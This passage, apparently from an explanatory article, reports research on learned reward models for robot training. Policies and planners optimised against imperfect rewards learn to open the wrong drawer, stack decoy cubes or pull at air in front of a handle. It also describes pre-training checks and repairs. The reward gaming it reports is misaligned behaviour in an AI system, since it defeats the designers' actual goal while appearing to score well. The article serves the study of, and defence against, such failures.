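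Under strong optimisation, exp(r/β) grows so steeply with r that an outcome's average score matters less than whether it has the very highest scores. Luo and colleagues saw this in a separate experiment, where they froze the policy and trained only a small program that chose which of 24 fixed random inputs to give it. In two runs with one training algorithm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 22 to 107 out of 128 attempts, and successes fell from 22 to 8. The drop in successes makes this problem easier to notice than the milder case.

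The wider set of frozen-policy experiments covered both of the paper's tasks, two reward models and two algorithms. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 training runs. They never clearly increased on the drawer task with LIV, an older image-based reward, so the problem depends on the reward and the task.

The formula is only approximate when training changes the whole policy. With β set to match the rise in Robometer's score, it predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-drawer failures, but the measured increase over eight runs was 10.2 points. The formula only accounts for changes in how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, while real training also creates new ones. In Shapira and colleagues' version for a yes-or-no behaviour, the change is proportional to p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the behaviour's initial frequency. The predicted change is therefore zero if the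 initial policy never shows the behaviour, so the formula cannot predict the emergence of new behaviours.

### Predicting the result before training

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The score for stacking the target therefore had to be compared with the score for stacking the decoy, not with the average score of all attempts.

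Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions. With a decoy that was almost the same red as the target, this mattered more than which cube it was. With a blue decoy, the colour mattered more. The researchers wrote down a prediction for each layout before training three policies on it:

| Layout | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
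| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, training with both near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. When the reward was true success instead, decoy stacks disappeared in every layout.

In the middle row, decoy stacks had an average score of 0.52, well above the 0.34 for all attempts but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. Someone who compared them with all attempts would have wrongly predicted an increase. To choose the right comparison, a designer has to know which behaviours the policy trades against each other. The researchers learned this by swapping the cubes.

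They turned the rule into a check that a lab can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy once. They used between 120 and 512 attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The check was correct in all nine studies in which they trained the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. The nine studies cover only two tasks, and eight use Robometer in some form, so they aren't independent tests. The check would also have raised an alarm on the real robot. In videos of the initial policy's trials, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

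Labelling is practical because it covers a few hundred attempts rather than the 5,040 in a training run. But it only identifies failures that someone has already thought of. A lab that had never considered the upper drawer would have labelled those attempts "other failures" and found nothing wrong.

The paper tests only this one kind of failure, with one to eight training runs per reward. The results might differ for spills, excessive force or damaged objects. Both tasks also include a wrong object that the policy already goes for in roughly one attempt in six, so the results don't show how often ordinary robot training goes wrong in this way.

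### Putting the other drawer back

Luo and colleagues' repair changes the images given to the reward model. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and re-renders the video for Robometer to score. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back where it started and the middle one still shut. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted no increase in these failures.

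Training with these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training with the true opening. In the stacking layout where Robometer had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

The researchers also tried a simpler repair, setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, but it made the policy much worse. The initial policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them, and the number of successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

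Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can put objects back and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It can't be used when a robot trains in the real world, although a policy trained this way in simulation can run on a real robot. It also hides side effects. If the arm knocks over a vase on its way to the middle drawer, the new frames show the vase standing, and the robot loses no reward. A designer who cares about the vase would have to penalise knocking it over separately.

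### When success itself suffers

A learned reward can also leave a robot worse at its task than a simpler reward would. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, trained a real two-armed robot with the same training method that Robometer's developers had used on their Franka arm. They compared a plain success reward, Robometer, and their own reward model. The table shows successes in 30 trials after 90 training episodes:

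| Task | Before training | Success reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the hand-over task, Robometer did worse than the plain success reward after 30, 60 and 90 episodes. Its extra feedback apparently made learning harder.

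RARM compares the robot's last five frames with clips from one successful demonstration. It gives a reward only for a confident match with a later point in the demonstration than the robot has reached before. In one pair of clothes-folding attempts, scored by the same rule, the failed attempt collected 88% as much reward as the successful one with Robometer and 50% with RARM. These results come from RARM's developers, and the table counts only successes, so we can't tell from it whether the Robometer policies had learned to exploit the reward or had just learned little from a noisy one.

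Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, separated these possibilities more cleanly by leaving out policy training altogether. Their simulated robots start from a policy that copies demonstrations. At every step, a planner generates 256 variations on what that policy would do over the next 20 steps, scores them with a learned reward, and carries out the first action of a weighted average. In a gentle search the weights are nearly equal, and in a hard search almost all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan. The learned rewards came from pairwise comparisons. These are the true returns:

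| Task and source of comparisons | Copied policy alone | Hard search, true reward | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 300 by a person | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |
| Half-cheetah, 2,000 crowd-sourced | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd-sourced | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |

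With the learned reward, searching harder made every result worse. With the true reward, it helped in every row except the hopper's, where the result got worse because a plan that looks good for 20 steps can end in a fall later.

The most accurate reward, learned from a person's comparisons, gave the worst result. It ranked 97% of new pairs correctly, but hard search with it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle. The copied policy opened the drawer every time.

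The person had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but in none when they used only the clear pairs in their true order. The planner has to choose between plans that are nearly alike, and the accuracy test had left out those comparisons. Similarly, the reward from 500 simulated comparisons ranked 88% of new pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true value.

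They also proved a limit on how misleading the selection can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the candidate plans. If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k of N plans, the true improvement can differ from the apparent one by at most

σ · √(N/k − 1)

Choosing the best half of the plans gives a factor of 1, and choosing the single best of 256 gives about 16. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no way of choosing can guarantee an improvement. The formula may help explain a result in *Robometer*, where the model picked the best of six predicted futures at each step and raised a real arm's success rate from 20% to 70%. The factor for one in six is 2.2, so errors could do much less harm.

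Searching hard against a learned reward doesn't always lead to exploitation. On a window-opening task, searching against the learned reward worked better than not searching, regardless of how many comparisons the reward was trained on.

The most useful remedy in these experiments was to collect comparisons of the planner's own behaviour. When Bakshi and Bose drew half of the 500 simulated drawer comparisons from that behaviour, the return from hard search rose from 504 to 834. Using five rewards instead of one, with a penalty where they differed, raised it to 975, above the copied policy's return. VICE similarly adds the policy's latest behaviour to the classifier's failure examples.

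A more cautious remedy uses 100 ranked pairs of the planner's candidates to decide how hard to search. With rankings based on the true return, the robot succeeded in every drawer and plate run, but its return was only 86% to 94% of the copied policy's, so it would have had a higher return without the planner. With human rankings, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the ranker was the author whose comparisons had trained the drawer reward, and in all 10 when the other author ranked the pairs. A person can easily miss mistakes in a reward learned from their own judgments if those judgments contained the same mistakes.
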